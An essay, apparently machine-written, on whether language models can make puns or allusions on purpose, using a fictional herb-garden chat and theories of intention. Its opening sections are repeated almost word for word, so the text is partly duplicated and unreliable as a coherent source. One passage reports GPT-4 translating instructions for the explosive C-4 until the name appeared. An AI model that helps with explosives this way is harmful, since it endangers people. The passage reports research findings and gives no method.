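# Whether Language Models Can Joke or Allude on Purpose

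## The question, and how a language model writes a sentence

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue any text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their replies contain puns, running jokes and echoes of well-known books, sometimes because a user asked for them and sometimes unprompted. Some of the unprompted ones look deliberate, and occasionally a user suspects that the model placed a joke to see whether anyone would notice. Whether a language model can do that, or can mean any joke at all, depends partly on what the network computes and partly on what meaning a joke involves. Computer scientists study the network by experiment, while philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes to mean something, mostly with human speakers in mind.

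### A conversation about a herb garden

Later sections return to the following fictional conversation. A user asks a model to help plan a small herb garden and mentions a bare strip between the sage and the path. The model recommends a creeping variety and writes that "thyme will fill the gap". The user also wants to plant lilacs along the fence, in April if possible. The model replies that April is a cruel month to plant lilacs and suggests autumn. The conversation moves on to drainage, slugs and watering. Ten turns later, the user asks whether the bed will thrive, and the model answers, "thyme will tell".

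The last remark is clearly wordplay, because the idiom is "time will tell" and the sentence makes no sense if it is only about the herb. "Thyme will fill the gap" is harder to judge. It works as plain gardening advice, but someone might also say "time will fill the gap" about a young flower bed. The lilac remark resembles the opening of T. S. Eliot's 1922 poem *The Waste Land*, "April is the cruellest month, breeding / Lilacs out of the dead land", because both mention April, cruelty and lilacs in one sentence. A gardener who had never read Eliot could still call April cruel because of late frosts.

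### Pun, callback, delayed joke, allusion

The usual definitions of a pun include an intention. *SemEval-2017 Task 7* (Miller, Hempelmann and Gurevych, 2017), a report on a competition for programs that find and interpret English puns, defines a pun as wordplay in which a word suggests two or more meanings "for an intended humorous or rhetorical effect". The definition on the competition's web page, SemEval-2017's *Task Description*, is more explicit that the speaker or writer intends the word to carry both meanings at once. These definitions cause no problem when all the jokes come from people, but under them, anyone who calls a language model's "thyme will tell" a pun has already granted that the model intended it. Here, "pun" will therefore mean only a word or phrase that supports two readings at once, whatever produced it.

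In some puns the two meanings share a spelling, and in others they belong to words that sound alike but are spelled differently. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on computational humour, gives "croaked" as an example of the first kind, since it can mean both "spoke hoarsely" and "died". "Thyme" for "time" is an example of the second.

A callback is a joke that returns to something said earlier, whether or not anyone planted the earlier remark for it. A delayed joke is one whose setup somebody planted to prepare the payoff. The two can look identical in writing. "Thyme will tell" is a callback if it picks up the first mention of thyme, but it completes a delayed joke only if somebody made that first mention to set it up. An allusion is an indirect reference to another work that the reader is left to recognise. "Reference" also suggests that somebody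 is doing the referring, so "echo" is the safer word for a mere resemblance, such as the one between the lilac remark and Eliot's line.

The dominant theory of humour in philosophy and psychology is the incongruity theory, which holds that humour arises when something violates our mental patterns and expectations. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* finds hints of the idea in Aristotle and connects it with stand-up comedy, where the set-up creates an expectation and the punch line violates it. Some psychologists add that the pleasure lies in resolving the incongruity. For example, when Mae West said that marriage is a great institution but that she was not ready for an institution, listeners needed a moment to find the second sense of the word. Incongruity alone is not enough, because a violated expectation can also frighten or disgust. The philosopher Michael Clark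 therefore requires that a person perceive something as incongruous, enjoy perceiving it, and enjoy the incongruity at least partly for itself. These conditions all concern the person who is amused, so a remark can meet them even if nobody meant it as a joke. The user's laughter at "thyme will tell" therefore doesn't show whether the pun was intended.

### Six ways the passage could have come about

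The explanations below ask for more and more from the model.

- The match could be coincidence. Thyme is a sensible plant for a gap, April frosts are real, and the user supplies the second meaning. The model needs nothing beyond competent gardening advice. This fits the two early remarks much better than "thyme will tell", which nobody would write as advice.
- The wording could be recalled text. "Thyme will tell" is the kind of pun one expects on garden signs and in recipe headlines, and Eliot's first line is famous. A model that has stored such phrases can reproduce them when herbs or April come up.
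- The model could have a learned joking style. If its training favoured a light, playful tone, puns will turn up wherever the vocabulary offers one, and herbs offer several. The model then needs a general tendency to joke and has no particular designs on this conversation.
- The last line could be a callback that the model hit on late. "Thyme will fill the gap" was innocent when the model wrote it, and ten turns later its presence in the conversation helped to bring about the pun. The earlier remark has to influence the later one, and that is all.
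- The joke could be planned. In that case something in the model already represented a later payoff when it wrote "thyme will fill the gap", and that representation helped to shape the sentence. It must then also survive ten turns about slugs and drainage, or the model must rebuild it from the text.
- The model could have planted the joke to see whether the user notices. This takes everything that a plan takes, and on top of it some representation of the user as a reader who may or may not catch the joke, with the catching as part of the point.

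Several of these explanations can be true together. A comedian can plan for a week to use a very old pun. Similarly, a model could recall "thyme will tell" from its training text, have a style that makes puns likely, and still produce this one because thyme had come up earlier. The three remarks may also have different origins. The gap could be a coincidence, the lilacs could be recalled from Eliot, and the ending could be a callback to the coincidence. But the first "thyme" cannot be both an accident and the setup of a planned joke.

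Only some of these explanations describe something that counts as intended, and which ones do depends on theories of intention, which the next section covers. We also need a rough picture of how the model produces its words to see what evidence could distinguish the explanations.

### How the model arrives at its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "time" is usually one token; a rarer one such as "thyme" may take more. When the user asks whether the bed will thrive, the whole conversation so far goes into the network, including the model's own earlier replies. The network runs once, and this run is a forward pass. What comes out, as Zhong puts it in the lecture *Pretraining Large Language Models*, is a probability distribution over next tokens. The system draws one token from the distribution, which is called sampling.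 It then adds that token to the text and runs the network again, a loop that Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, describes for text completion in general. The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{conversation}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers and treating "thyme" as one token, that at the start of the final reply the network gives "time" a probability of 0.7, "thyme" 0.2, and all other tokens 0.1 combined. Then about one run in five will contain the pun. The random draw explains why this run had the joke and another did not, but not why "thyme" had a probability of 0.2 when it would be near zero in a conversation about mortgages. The draw alone therefore does not show that the joke was an accident. The six explanations give competing reasons for the 0.2 probability.

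During a forward pass, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which each layer of the network transforms and passes to the next. Researchers can link some patterns in the activations to concepts, and they call these patterns features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude, the company's own model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Dallas being in Texas, which led to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Adding or suppressing features to see how the output changes is called steering. A feature can be present without affecting the output, so the changed answer is better evidence that the model used the Texas features than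 their presence alone. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a few tens of words can take hours of human effort to analyze; a ten-turn conversation is much longer than that.

The network acquires its abilities in two main stages. In pretraining it predicts the next token in books, news articles, code and forum threads, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the true next token more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. With the numbers above, the penalty is about 0.36 if the document goes on with "time" and 1.61 if it goes on with "thyme". Loakman and colleagues see a conflict with humour, because training rewards the expected continuation and a joke needs an unexpected one. The conflict is real, but I think it is easy to overstate, because a network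 trained on many jokes can give a fairly high probability to a word that surprises the hearer. In a thread where gardeners trade puns, "thyme" may well be the most likely next word.

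## The question, and how a language model writes a sentence

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their replies sometimes contain puns, running jokes and echoes of well-known books, whether or not the user asked for them. Some of the unrequested ones look deliberate, and users occasionally suspect that the model placed a joke to see whether anyone would notice. Whether a language model can do that, or can mean any joke at all, depends partly on what the network computes and partly on what it is to mean a joke. Computer scientists study the network by experiment, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes to mean something, mostly with human speakers in mind.

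### A conversation about a herb garden

The following conversation is invented, and later sections refer back to it. A user asks a model to help plan a small herb garden and mentions a bare strip between the sage and the path. The model recommends creeping thyme and writes that "thyme will fill the gap". The user also wants to plant lilacs along the fence, in April if possible. The model replies that April is a cruel month to plant lilacs and suggests autumn. Ten turns later, after discussing drainage, slugs and watering, the user asks whether the bed will thrive, and the model answers, "thyme will tell".

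The last remark is clearly wordplay on the idiom "time will tell", because it makes no literal sense about a herb. "Thyme will fill the gap" is harder to judge. It works as plain gardening advice, but someone might also say "time will fill the gap" about a young flower bed. The lilac remark resembles the opening of T. S. Eliot's 1922 poem *The Waste Land*: "April is the cruellest month, breeding / Lilacs out of the dead land". A gardener who had never read Eliot could still call April cruel because of late frosts. The resemblance depends on April, cruelty and lilacs appearing together in one sentence.

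### Pun, callback, delayed joke, allusion

The usual definitions of a pun include an intention. *SemEval-2017 Task 7* (Miller, Hempelmann and Gurevych, 2017), which reports on a competition for programs that find and interpret English puns, defines a pun as wordplay in which a word suggests two or more meanings "for an intended humorous or rhetorical effect". The competition's web page, SemEval-2017's *Task Description*, states more explicitly that the speaker or writer intends the word to carry both meanings at once. These definitions work well when people wrote all the jokes, but under them, calling a language model's "thyme will tell" a pun assumes that the model intended it. Here, "pun" therefore means only a word or phrase that supports two readings at once, whatever produced it.

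In some puns, both readings have the same spelling. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on computational humour, gives the example of "croaked", which can describe a way of speaking or mean "died". Other puns use words that sound alike but are spelled differently, such as "thyme" for "time".

A callback is a joke that returns to something said earlier, whether or not anyone planted the earlier remark for it. A delayed joke is one whose setup somebody placed earlier to prepare for the payoff. The two can look identical on the page. "Thyme will tell" is a callback if it returns to the first mention of thyme, but it completes a delayed joke only if somebody put that first mention there to prepare for it. An allusion is an indirect reference to another work, which the reader has to recognise without help. "Reference" suggests that somebody is referring,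 so "echo" is a safer word for a mere resemblance, such as the one between the lilac remark and Eliot's line.

The dominant theory of humour in philosophy and psychology is the incongruity theory, which holds that humour arises when something violates our mental patterns and expectations. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* traces the idea to hints in Aristotle and connects it with stand-up comedy, where the set-up creates an expectation and the punch line violates it. Some psychologists add that the pleasure lies in resolving the incongruity. When Mae West said that marriage is a great institution but that she was not ready for an institution, her hearers needed a moment to find the second sense of the word. Incongruity alone is not enough, because a violated expectation can also frighten or disgust. The philosopher Michael Clark therefore requires that a person perceive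 something as incongruous, enjoy perceiving it, and enjoy the incongruity at least partly for itself. These conditions concern only the person who is amused, and a remark can meet them even if nobody meant it as a joke, so the user's laughter at "thyme will tell" is not evidence of whether the pun was intended.

### Six ways the passage could have come about

The explanations below ask for more and more from the model.

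- The match could be coincidence. Thyme is a sensible plant for a gap, April frosts are real, and the user supplies the second meaning. The model needs nothing beyond competent gardening advice. This fits the two early remarks much better than "thyme will tell", which nobody would write as advice.
- The wording could be recalled text. "Thyme will tell" is the kind of pun one expects on garden signs and in recipe headlines, and Eliot's first line is famous. A model that has stored such phrases can reproduce them when herbs or April come up.
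- The model could have a learned joking style. If its training favoured a light, playful tone, puns will turn up wherever the vocabulary offers one, and herbs offer several. This takes a general tendency to joke and nothing specific to the conversation.
- The last line could be a callback that arose late. "Thyme will fill the gap" was innocent when the model wrote it, and ten turns later its presence in the conversation helped to bring about the pun. The earlier remark has to influence the later one, and that is all.
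- The model could have planned the joke. In that case something in the network already represented a later payoff when the model wrote "thyme will fill the gap", and that representation helped to shape the sentence. It must then also survive ten turns about slugs and drainage, or the network must rebuild it from the text.
- The model could have planted the joke to see whether the user notices. This takes everything that a plan takes, and on top of it some representation of the user as a reader who may or may not catch the joke, with the catching as part of the point.

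Several of these explanations can be true together. A comedian can plan for a week to use a very old pun. Similarly, a model could recall "thyme will tell" from its training text, have a style that makes puns likely, and still produce this one because thyme had come up before. The three remarks may also have different origins. The gap could be a coincidence, the lilacs a fragment of Eliot, and the ending a callback to the coincidence. But the first "thyme" cannot have been both an accident and the setup of a planned joke.

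Only some of these explanations describe something we should call "intended", and which ones do depends on theories of intention, which the next section covers. We also need a rough picture of how the model produces words to know what evidence could distinguish between the explanations.

### How the model arrives at its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "time" is usually one token; a rarer one such as "thyme" may take more. When the user asks whether the bed will thrive, the whole conversation so far goes into the network, including the model's own earlier replies. The network runs once, and this run is a forward pass. What comes out, according to Zhong, in *Pretraining Large Language Models*, is a probability distribution over next tokens. The system then draws one token from the distribution, a step known as sampling,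 adds it to the text and runs the network again. Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, describes the same loop for text completion in general. The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{conversation}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers and treating "thyme" as one token, that at the start of the final reply the network gives "time" a probability of 0.7, "thyme" 0.2, and all other tokens a combined 0.1. About one run in five will then begin with "thyme". The random draw explains why this run had the joke and another did not, but it does not explain why "thyme" had a probability of 0.2, when in a conversation about mortgages it would be near zero. The rival explanations of the last line are different accounts of where that 0.2 came from.

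Inside a forward pass, the text becomes long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer transforms and passes to the next. Researchers can link some patterns in the activations to concepts, and they call these patterns features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which researchers asked the company's model, Claude, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Dallas being in Texas, and these connected to a separate concept, that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

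Steering means adding or suppressing a feature to see how the output changes. Swapping a feature gives better evidence than observing it, since a feature can be present without affecting the output, and here the answer changed with the swap. But the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Understanding that computation can take hours of human effort for a prompt of a few tens of words, and a ten-turn conversation about a garden is much longer.

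The network acquires its abilities in two main stages. In pretraining it predicts the next token in books, news articles, code and forum threads, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. With the numbers above, the penalty is about 0.36 if the document continues with "time" and 1.61 if it continues with "thyme". Loakman and colleagues see a conflict between this training and humour, because training rewards the expected continuation and a joke needs an unexpected one. But a word that surprises the hearer can be predictable to a network that has processed many jokes. In a thread where gardeners trade puns, "thyme" may well be the most likely next word.

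Post-training turns this general predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the weights to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what the developers want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining already teaches a network to simulate many characters, because continuing a story or a forum argument well requires modelling what the people in it believe and want. They argue that post-training then refines one such character, and they list a sense of humour among its traits. They are unsure how complete this account is.

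Some developers deliberately shape the character's manner, and a joking style could come from that training. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* covers the practice. The style could also draw on pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took features that were strongly active on text by sarcastic humans and injected them into the model's activations, which made the Assistant sarcastic. A later section discusses whether a joke belongs to the character or to the network behind it.

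Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and extra computation during use, rather than to larger models alone. The model generates this reasoning in the same loop, one token at a time, and each step becomes part of the text that the network reads next. A model could therefore write "bring the thyme back at the end" before its first reply, and anyone with access to the reasoning could read the plan. Without such a note, a plan would have to exist in the activations alone.

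### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves open

"The model only predicts the next word" is correct as a description of a language model's output. Stanford University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes systems that assign probabilities to sequences of words, sample possible next words, and learn by guessing the next word. Many people conclude that a model cannot be planning jokes, so the whole question looks confused to them. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper complains that such statements about next-word prediction are seldom false but still mislead.

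Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that next-token prediction doesn't explain the differences between models. They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg. Likewise, the fact that a model predicts the next word cannot explain why it makes the pun "thyme will tell" about a garden, because a model that answers "time will tell" also predicts the next word.

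Their other argument is about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it for play. Similarly, language models start with next-token prediction, and developers then optimise them to answer questions, give advice and make jokes. This may show that joking is one of a chat model's functions, but it helps less here because a system built to joke could do so entirely by recalling old jokes.

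Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes the target of training from the mechanism that training produces. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. For language models, the essay cites an Anthropic team's study of how Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The team found that the network tracks quantities such as the position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by something like rotation. Nobody could have inferred this mechanism from the training objective alone. The example shows that predicting a token can involve elaborate computation, but it is no evidence that the computation includes a purpose.

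The training objective doesn't guarantee foresight either. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites a finding that language models predict the next token of web text better than humans do, but argues that such a model may still be poor at planning. It gives an example of a task on which next-token prediction fails, and attributes the failure to the prediction method rather than the network's architecture. On this view, a model could be fluent, even witty, without planning past the current word. However, Anthropic reports that in an experiment with rhyming couplets, Claude chose a rhyme before it began the line.

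## What it takes to do something on purpose

If a model picks its rhyme before it starts the line, it is natural to say that it meant to end the line that way, but "meant to" covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and acting intentionally. In the garden conversation, the model could have intended, at the first mention of thyme, to make a joke ten turns later. It could have written "thyme will tell" with the intention of amusing the user. Or it could have punned intentionally. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1950s book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, thought it implausible that "intention" has a separate meaning in each case. She took our temptation to say so as a sign that we understand the concept badly.

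Conradie (2014) lists the three most influential theories of intention as those of Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman. All three philosophers wrote about people and described them as having beliefs and wants. When this report uses those words for a language model, it means internal states that function as beliefs and wants do in people. Whether a model has a mind is a separate question, which the report discusses later.

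### Anscombe: which description, and why?

One event has many true descriptions. In its last line, the model answered a question, mentioned a herb, repeated a word from its first reply and made a pun. It also annoyed the user, if the user hates puns. For Anscombe, an act is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. So "Did the model write that on purpose?" has no answer until someone specifies which description they mean. The model could have answered the user's question intentionally and made the pun by accident.

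Anscombe used the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason, to find the descriptions under which an act is intentional. Suppose a gardener texts "thyme will tell" to a friend. Asked why, she might say that it sounds like "time will tell", and asked why she wanted that, she might say that her friend needed cheering up. If she replies "Oh, I hadn't noticed", the question doesn't apply to the pun, though it may still apply to the mention of the herb. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, points out that these answers run in the opposite order to practical reasoning. Here they go from the word to the pun to the friend's mood, while someone working out what to write would start from the mood and end at the word. Anscombe did not think that people have to go through such reasoning in their heads, and an act that took no thought can still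 have this order of means and ends.

A chatbot can answer "Why?" fluently whatever produced the pun, so its answer is weak evidence that the pun was intended. Another of Anscombe's ideas applies more directly to the network. She compared a shopper's list with the list that a detective makes while following the shopper around. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. An activation pattern for "thyme" could record that the conversation has mentioned thyme, like the detective's list, or push the text towards mentioning it, like the shopper's. Researchers who find such a pattern still have to work out which it does.

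### Davidson: reasons as causes

Someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The model might represent "time" alongside "thyme" and have a trained tendency to be playful, yet write "thyme will tell" only because it had stored the line as a stock phrase. Davidson argued in a 1963 paper that the reason has to cause the act, a view Linne sets beside Anscombe's book in *Intention and Reasons for Action*. For Davidson, a reason combines a pro-attitude, which is any kind of favouring, with a belief that the act would serve it. On this account, "thyme will tell" is an intended pun if the model wrote "thyme" because it had something like a favourable attitude to joking and something like a belief that the word would make a joke. Steering experiments could provide evidence about the cause. If researchers suppressed the representation of "time" and the model wrote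 "thyme" just as often, the second meaning was probably not among the causes.

Davidson also held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". The model's last line could therefore be intentional as an answer to the user, and so count as an action, even if the pun in it was an accident.

However, an action isn't done on purpose just because a want and a belief caused it. Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding a companion on a rope and realises that he could save his own life by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go accidentally. His want to be safe and his belief that letting go would make him safe caused him to let go, but he did not do it on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

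Jokes can come about this way too. Suppose a best man plans to end his speech by calling the groom "my oldest fiend". He worries about the line so much that he says "fiend" by mistake in his second sentence, where he meant to say "friend". The guests laugh, as he had hoped they would at the end. His wish for a laugh and his belief that the word would get one caused him to say it, but he didn't make the joke on purpose.

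A network could do something similar. Suppose the model already represents its closing pun while it is writing about hosepipes, and this activity happens to raise the probability of "thyme" there too, so it writes "give it thyme to soak in". Steering would confirm that the representation of the pun caused the word, but not that the model was joking at that point. Davidson himself despaired of spelling out what kind of cause makes an act intentional. A common suggestion is that the intention has to guide the act, so that the act would have been suitably different in different circumstances. The best man's slip fails this condition, because his nerves could have produced it whether or not that sentence was a good place for a joke.

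Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat the climber differently. They count an act as intended only if the agent had at least two options, and they argue that the climber had no alternative at the moment he let go. The difficulty then is deciding what options the agent had, which is unclear for a language model. Any token could come next, but the text so far fixes the probabilities and a random draw selects the token.

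### Bratman: settling the matter

Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that an intention is a distinct state with its own role, not just a combination of desires and beliefs, as some philosophers hold. A writer can go on wanting both to end on a pun and to end on a sober summary. Once she intends to end on the pun, she has settled the matter. She doesn't reopen it without a reason, she looks for ways to carry it out, and she rejects options that would get in its way.

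If the model intended from the start to close with "thyme will tell", that intention should affect the earlier turns. The model would need to bring up thyme early and should avoid making the joke on turn four. If the user asked whether sedum would suit the gap better, the plan should count at least slightly against switching. The plan should also last through the turns about slugs and drainage unless something in the conversation gives a reason to drop it. Experimenters can look for all of these effects, which makes Bratman's theory especially useful for delayed jokes.

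Bratman also denied that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do exactly that. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, each with its own target, and the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. The player tries for both and hits one, and she hits it intentionally. But if she had intended to hit that target, she would equally have intended to hit the other, and she knew she couldn't hit both. A model with several possible punch lines active at once might be in her position, and whichever line it produces could be intentional even though it had not settled on that line beforehand.

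### A pun without a plan

The philosopher John Searle distinguished a prior intention, formed before the act, from an intention in action, which is the purpose in the act itself. A prior intention may never lead to an act, as when people are unable to go through with it, change their minds or forget (McDowell, 2011). McDowell adds that people can act intentionally on the spur of the moment, with no prior intention. Proust (2012), in *Action*, likewise attributes to Searle the view that unplanned actions are still intentional and share part of their structure with planned ones.

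A person can make a pun on purpose without planning it. A friend texts a gardener to ask whether her new herb bed will survive, and she types back "thyme will tell" before she has thought about it. She would rightly object if anyone called the pun an accident. By the same reasoning, a model could make the pun on purpose even if nothing in it represented the pun before the final reply. The joke would only have to guide the model's choice of the word "thyme" as it produced it.

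Planning is still strong evidence of intent, because a setup written for the sake of a later payoff is hard to explain as coincidence or recalled text. The absence of a plan is evidence that a delayed joke was unintended, but it is only weak evidence about a spontaneous one. Intent is harder to establish for spontaneous puns because a model can produce either a memorized phrase or a new pun within a token or two, and the two look the same in the output.

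Searle's distinction also helps explain the best man's slip. He had a prior intention to say "fiend" at the end of the speech, but when the word slipped out, his intention in action was to say "friend". Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, credits the distinction with helping to solve several problems of this kind. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions*, argues that there are not two kinds of intention here. The point about puns still holds if she is right, because it requires only a difference in timing between a purpose formed ten turns ahead and one present in the act.

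### Would the model still do it if the payoff were already supplied?

The claim that a joke guided a model's choice of word is a claim about what the model would have written otherwise. Computer scientists have built definitions of intention from this idea. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough version, an agent intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to bring about that outcome.

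Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and, as he foresaw, destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. In simplified notation, let $a$ be the act, $a'$ an alternative, $U$ the value of the result to the agent, and $Y_a$ the outcome that $a$ produces. The agent intends that outcome if

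$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[U_{Y \leftarrow Y_a}(a')\big]$$

and if no smaller part of the outcome would satisfy the inequality. The right-hand side is the expected value of the alternative when something outside the agent's control guarantees the outcome.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a successful closing pun is worth 3 to the model and that wording the first reply as a setup loses 1, because plainer wording would be clearer. The setup then yields 2 and the plain wording 0. If the pun were going to succeed anyway, the plain wording would yield 3 and the model would choose it instead, so the model intends the pun to succeed when it chooses the setup. Now suppose the setup also leads the user to buy an extra pot of thyme, which is worth nothing to the model. If the user were going to buy the pot anyway, the plain wording would still yield 0 and the model would still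 choose the setup, so the purchase is a side effect.

The condition about smaller parts deals with mixed motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test outcomes in groups and keep the smallest group that would leave him no reason to act if its outcomes were going to happen anyway.

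Mixed motives are a problem for "thyme will fill the gap" as well, because the sentence gives sound advice. A model would still recommend thyme even if no joke were possible. Whether the joke looks intended therefore depends on the alternative we compare the sentence with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both the money and the impression if the alternative is not working, but only the impression if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Likewise, if we compare the model's sentence with silence, we mostly learn why it recommended thyme. It is more useful to compare it with "creeping thyme will cover the bare strip", which makes the same recommendation, so that only the choice of wording is left to explain.

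Ward and colleagues object that the 2018 definition allows an agent to intend things it cannot influence. They describe a video recommender whose best result is a user who falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under the older definition it intends the user to keep watching only in that case. In their own version, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own picture of the world. This definition excludes resemblances that only the reader notices. If the lilac remark reminded the user of Eliot but nothing in the model connected the two, the allusion was not intended, however apt it was.

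We can't directly observe how much a language model values making a pun, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention, which checks whether the model changes its behaviour when the outcome is already guaranteed. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to get the user to say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the question already contained the word "banana", it simply approved, and when the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. In a variant, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana".

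The variant comes close to planting a setup for a later payoff. But these were single demonstrations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 does this. The experimenters had also given GPT-4 the goal and, in the monkey variant, asked it to write out its reasoning, whereas nobody asked for a joke about thyme.

An experimenter could adapt the method to the garden by running the first turn many times and counting how often the model words its advice so that "thyme" can also be heard as "time". In one version, the user says she has already bought a sign for the bed that reads "thyme will tell", so the pun has already been made. In another, she says a program will translate every reply into German before she reads it. The German words, "Thymian" and "Zeit", don't sound alike, so the pun would be lost. If the model chooses the wording to set up a later pun, the wording should become rarer in both versions.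 If the wording comes from gardening vocabulary or a general habit of joking, it should stay about as common, apart from any other effects of the new prompts.

Those other effects can be serious. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence told GPT-4 that the user already had this knowledge, but it also named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until it saw the name, or that the name may have tipped the balance from being helpful to being harmless. Someone who read the test naively would conclude instead that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. In the garden example, the sign might make the model more likely to pun on thyme, and the mention of translation might make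 its writing plainer in general. The experimenter would need controls, such as a sign with a joke about slugs and a check on whether unrelated jokes also become rarer when translation is mentioned.

Passing the test would not be conclusive either. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition can ascribe intent to any system that changes its behaviour when the outcome is already guaranteed. A thermostat would qualify, since it stops heating once the room is warm. They think the definition fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent pursuing a goal, and they say it is unclear how closely language models resemble one.

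It is also easy to misidentify a system's goal. In some experiments, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. The agent seemed to be going for the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Similarly, a model that ends chats about gardening with puns might be aiming for a cheerful ending, and puns might be one way to get it.

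Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for attributing goals to language-model agents. They propose combining behavioural tests with analysis of a model's internal representations, and try this on an agent that navigates a grid.

### Williams: states that resemble intentions

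Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, focuses on models' internal representations in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?". The abstract is on his PhilPeople page, and he explained the argument in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* when the paper was a preprint under review.

Williams notes that researchers discuss beliefs and credences (degrees of confidence) in language models more often than intentions. Some evidence suggests that models have belief-like states. Statements a model treats as true produce activations in a different region of its activation space from statements it treats as false, and pushing the activations from one region towards the other can make the model deny that Paris is the capital of France. Intentions differ from beliefs in direction of fit. An intention guides action, as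 a shopping list does, while a belief is supposed to match the facts, like a detective's list of what the shopper bought. A network could therefore represent a text's contents very well without having any intentions about what to write next.

He takes five features of human intentions from the philosophical literature:

- Directive function: the state steers behaviour towards a result.
- Distality: it can concern the next second or next summer.
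- Abstraction: it can be as specific as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
- Commitment: it settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it prompts further intentions about means and excludes conflicting ones.

He then compares two kinds of representation with this list. The first kind is the function vector, an activation pattern that stands for a task. After examples such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a model forms a pattern for finding opposites. When researchers inserted that pattern while a model processed the single word "common", the model produced "rare". The second kind is the output feature, which promotes a particular output. In his example, from Anthropic's rhyming experiment, such features stood for possible rhyme words.

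Both kinds do fairly well on distality and abstraction, and output features do well on planning, since the rhyme affects the words that lead up to it. Williams also finds some directive function, with reservations. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured it for pumping. But in pretraining, a network predicts text that people wrote and generates none of its own, so its ability to steer its own output may be a by-product. Also, a model produces no words while it is processing the user's message, and at that stage the same representation may be closer to a description than to a directive.

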